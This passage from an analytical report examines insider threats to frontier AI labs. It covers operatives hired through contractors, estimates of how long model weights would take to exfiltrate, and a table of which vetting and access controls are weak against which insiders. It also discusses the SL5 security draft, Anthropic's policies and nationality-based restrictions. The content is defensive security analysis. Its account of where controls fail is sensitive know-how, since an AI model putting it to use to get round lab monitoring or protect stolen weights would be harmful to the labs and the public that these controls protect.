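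Operatives are well placed to reach AI labs through contractors. Outsourcing and IT service companies appear frequently in Okta's data because they are always hiring remote technical staff, and their employees often work inside several clients' systems. Conant and Tilley likewise consider contractors a more significant exposure for government than direct applications. An operative could gain access to an AI lab without applying to one, or even knowing in advance who the client would be.

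RAND's estimates support this only in part. For the smallest of the three groups in the table, using a vendor is more likely to succeed than placing a candidate. The two methods are equal for the middle group, and placing a candidate works better for the largest. This makes sense because a supplier usually sees only what its contract requires. The Mythos group could use the model, but nothing in Recorded Future's account suggests that they could copy its weights. Going through a contractor is probably the easier way to use a restricted model, while getting a job at the lab is probably the better way to learn how to build one.

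### What a junior hire could see

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has two terabytes of weights. Uploading them over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, long enough for a company to notice if it monitors its network. Copying them by screen recording would be impractical. A screen that shows 5,000 characters has room for 1,250 parameters at four characters each, so the whole model would take 800 million screens, or about 25 years at one screen per second.

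RAND similarly argues in its 2024 report that the size of the weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Staff can also use a model through an interface that does not let them read the weights, so most jobs at a lab do not require read access.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI take only a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation to pass on. They cite research finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a year of progress was worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power. The FBI says most operatives must record their screens, so opening the right document could be enough to take it out of the company.

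How much sensitive information a junior hire would see depends on how freely the lab shares it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a lab with no internal barriers, where a researcher asks a colleague how a training method depends on the data. The colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. Anyone in that channel who was hired under a false identity would then have the recipe, whatever their job title. The RAND paper also warns that an AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can reveal restricted parts to someone who is not allowed to open them.

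Operatives are not always junior. DTEX, a company that investigates insider threats, has found some who could switch other workers' access on and off, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. CrowdStrike, another security company, has had to tell customers that a senior developer was a malicious insider, according to a report in the same database. Junior workers may also be able to cause other kinds of harm. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though it acknowledges that little is known about the incident.

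Profiting from a stolen insight takes further work. Someone has to find the important minute in months of recordings, most of which would show routine work. The buyer or user then needs the chips, data and engineers to train a large model. Stolen weights are much easier to use, since they require only enough computing power to run the model. Insights would thus be the easiest thing for a North Korean operative at a lab to take, but probably the hardest for North Korea itself to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, however, that a thief without the means to exploit an insight could sell it to someone who has them.

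## Which vetting and access limits would help

An operative with a stolen identity, an employee who takes a bribe and a state-trained agent could all gain the same access to a lab's secrets, but they get past different checks. The table rates how well four measures would work against each. The ratings are judgements based on the criminal cases and how each measure works, not on test results.

| Insider | In-person identity checks | Device and location monitoring | Background investigation | Access limited to what the job requires |
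|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-identity hire | Strong if repeated | Strong against remote control of a laptop | Weak unless investigators confirm whose past they are checking | Limits the damage |
| Recruited insider | No effect | Weak | Moderate if repeated | Limits the damage |
| Agent trained for candidate placement | Little effect | Weak | Weak to moderate, better with government help | Limits the damage, unless the job itself needs the access |

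An identity check can only establish that employees are who they claim to be, so it would miss a recruited insider and usually an agent trained for candidate placement. A single meeting may not be enough to catch a false-identity hire, because facilitators already attend interviews and give fingerprints on operatives' behalf. A stand-in who can come to the office most days and discuss the work with colleagues is much harder to find. The state would need a capable engineer willing to live near the lab, and would lose most of what makes the remote schemes cheap. Requiring regular office work therefore pushes a state from mass applications towards candidate placement.

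Device and location monitoring means checking where a company laptop is, what is plugged into it and whether someone is controlling it remotely. It works against operatives because they are not where their laptops are. It reveals little about an employee who sits at their own desk and copies files they are allowed to open.

Background investigations are of limited use against hires with false identities. If the identity is stolen, investigators examine the victim's finances, travel and criminal record, which may be clean. Interviews with former colleagues help only if the investigator finds those colleagues independently and shows them a picture of the candidate, because operatives pose as one another's references.

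A background investigation can reveal debts or foreign ties that would make someone easier to recruit through bribery or coercion, but not those that arise later. An agent trained for the job is harder to catch, because the state can choose someone with a clean history. The agent's link to the state may appear only in intelligence files that private companies cannot search.

Access limits work in much the same way against all three, because the lab does not need to know who is hostile. However, they do not stop hostile people from being hired, and they are weakest against an agent who gets one of the few jobs that require access to the most sensitive material.

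### Identity in depth

In its October 2026 alert, the FBI says that no single indicator reliably identifies an operative. It recommends "identity in depth", in which employers combine many weak signals and keep verifying identity throughout employment, not only at hiring. These signals include remote desktop software, programs unrelated to the job, and repeated changes of bank account and address, which operatives make when their accounts are banned. Each may be innocent. Different departments also tend to notice different signals, with IT seeing the software, human resources the new address and a manager the missed video call.

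The FBI also suggests requiring a US passport or several forms of identification, live verification, and E-Verify, the federal system for confirming that someone may work in the United States. It says only that these steps "can raise friction". It advises against relying on lists of names that operatives have used, because a listed name may belong to someone whose identity they stole.

Requiring several warning signs before acting would wrongly flag far fewer legitimate workers, but it would also miss more operatives. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 remote workers, 10 of whom are operatives, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of operatives and 10% of everyone else. Acting on that sign alone would flag 8 operatives and 999 legitimate workers. If the company instead required three such signs, and they occurred independently within each group, it would flag about 5 operatives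 and 10 legitimate workers.

Real signals are not independent, so the true number of false alarms would be higher than 10. For example, an engineer who travels a lot may log in from unusual places, use remote desktop software and change address often, all for the same innocent reason. The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives that harm legitimate employees and filter out qualified applicants. It treats combined signals as grounds for closer scrutiny, which could mean a live identity check before anyone considers dismissal.

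Identity in depth addresses the top row of the table. Most of its signals would not reveal an employee who used their real identity but had agreed to work for a foreign state.

### Clearances and graded vetting

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting US security clearances for lab staff who handle model weights, training data or sensitive research. A clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, employment history and social media, and lying in one can have legal consequences as well as cost someone the job. Ordinary commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment.

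Labs cannot get clearances for their researchers just by requesting them. RAND explains that a government agency must sponsor the applicant, and that the applicant's official duties must require classified information. Most work on a commercial model presumably doesn't require it. Gekker and colleagues therefore offer a second option, in which investigators would use selected parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

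*AI Security Priorities* ranks enhanced government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but does not place them among the ten most important measures. Fourteen experts scored the priorities at a workshop and seven others assessed how hard each would be to carry out, so small differences in rank mean little. The ten most important measures do include two hardware protections that would guard weights even from some insiders. One keeps weights and code inside protected hardware while a model runs, and the other stores weights in a tamper-resistant module. The ranking fits the table, since these protections do not depend on judging anyone's character correctly.

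*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out a more detailed scheme. SL5 is the highest of the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report. The draft assigns every position to one of its own five levels, according to the position's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. It requires all employees to complete a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances. At the top two of these levels, investigators also interview the candidate and references.

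The obligations grow with each level. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, which would make things harder for an operative who holds several. The lab rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Someone could easily be recruited and copy files between screenings, so the draft also calls for continuous monitoring, which becomes more intensive at higher levels.

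The draft's access limits would be harder for operatives to get around than its vetting. Protected models and research would be kept on a network with no outside connection, and staff could reach it only from hardened rooms, so a facilitator would have no laptop to host. Sensitive operations involving the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them cleared to the highest level.

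A physical cap on outgoing data would also slow any theft of the weights. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about six months to copy instead of 44 hours. The cap would do little to protect algorithmic insights, which an employee could remember.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say labs may need government involvement to meet the threat they describe. They want labs to have the option of reaching Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 would take at least five years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organisations falls short of SL5. The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of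 Google DeepMind for contributing, but notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. It gave them 120 days, until early October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence and joint security exercises. The memorandum does not specify which employees the government would vet or what it would tell the company. Government vetting would probably help most against trained agents, because agencies can search records that labs cannot. To catch hires using false identities, the lab would still have to confirm that the person at the desk is the person whose name it sent to the government.

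### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's May 2025 policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by ASL-3, the security standard the company was about to apply to its most capable models. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for states. Under the May policy, a model met the standard if it was highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal its weights.

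According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger that ASL-3 addressed was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. This reasoning may be right about weapons misuse, but it does not address a state that wants the model or the research for its own use.

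In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so its firm commitment still builds on a standard that excluded state-backed insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the controls cover everyone up to the chief executive, and that stealing weights be difficult even for well-resourced attackers. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

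Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), updated on 19 October, sets out the company's nearer-term plans. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, whether people or AI systems. By July 2027, it aims to complete most of a list of security improvements to its internal systems. The policy describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and the public version of the roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers.

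Monitoring of this kind could help with all three kinds of insider because it tracks what people do with their access. As with identity in depth, the difficulty is that researchers routinely open many files and run unusual jobs, so an AI monitor would need to distinguish theft from ordinary curiosity.

In October 2024, Anthropic had also described more specific, non-binding plans for several internal clearance levels, an insider threat programme, research tools that give no direct access to weights, and fake model weights to lure intruders. Staff would need another employee's approval for temporary access to the real weights. Fake weights are especially useful against a trained agent, because an employee who opens them without a reason gives the lab evidence that a background investigation might have missed.

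### Nationality and privacy

In June 2026 the US government briefly treated access by foreign employees as an export problem. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

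Restricting access by nationality is poorly suited to catching North Korean operatives. Many of them pose as Americans, so the lab would record them as Americans and let them keep their access. American facilitators would also keep theirs, while foreign employees who gave their real nationality would lose it.

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. Excluding them would weaken the labs and could send some researchers to China, which actively recruits them. A lab might then lose more know-how through departures than the ban protected.

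Just Security proposes vetting employees according to what they can access, and judging them by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a check against government lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge would face a review of their foreign ties, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest review. US rules on military exports already include a similar provision, under which nationality alone does not bar access and companies can screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

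The proposal would let most foreign employees keep working, but nationality would still matter. A researcher with parents in China may face more questions than an equally trustworthy colleague without family there, because the researcher has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Employers would still need a licence for each Chinese employee who works with some controlled technology, and the employee could not do that work while the application was pending. US policy is to deny licences that would give Chinese nationals access to military technical data.

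Privacy law also limits deeper vetting in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. An employer that uses an outside firm to investigate someone's background must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. A candidate who is a foreign agent could learn from the report what the investigators know.

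Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's disclosure rules for a narrow set of jobs. Both options would protect the investigation, but applicants cannot correct mistakes in a report they are not allowed to see. That matters most for people whose identities operatives have stolen, because their records may show jobs they never held.

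### The cost to research

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research and make a lab less attractive to talented people. A rule in the SL5 draft illustrates how security could slow research. It bans interactive coding in the areas that hold the weights, so researchers could not write and run code there as they went along and would have to submit it for testing and approval first. The draft allows freer experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

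In May 2026, after initial discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated systems in the near future. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

Less drastic restrictions also affect how openly a lab can discuss its own work. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete versions of its risk reports with all staff who had regular internal clearance. The policy now requires sharing them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change partly to the company's growth. A larger staff makes it more likely that an employee is secretly working for someone else, but it also means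 that more honest employees cannot spot errors in the redacted parts.
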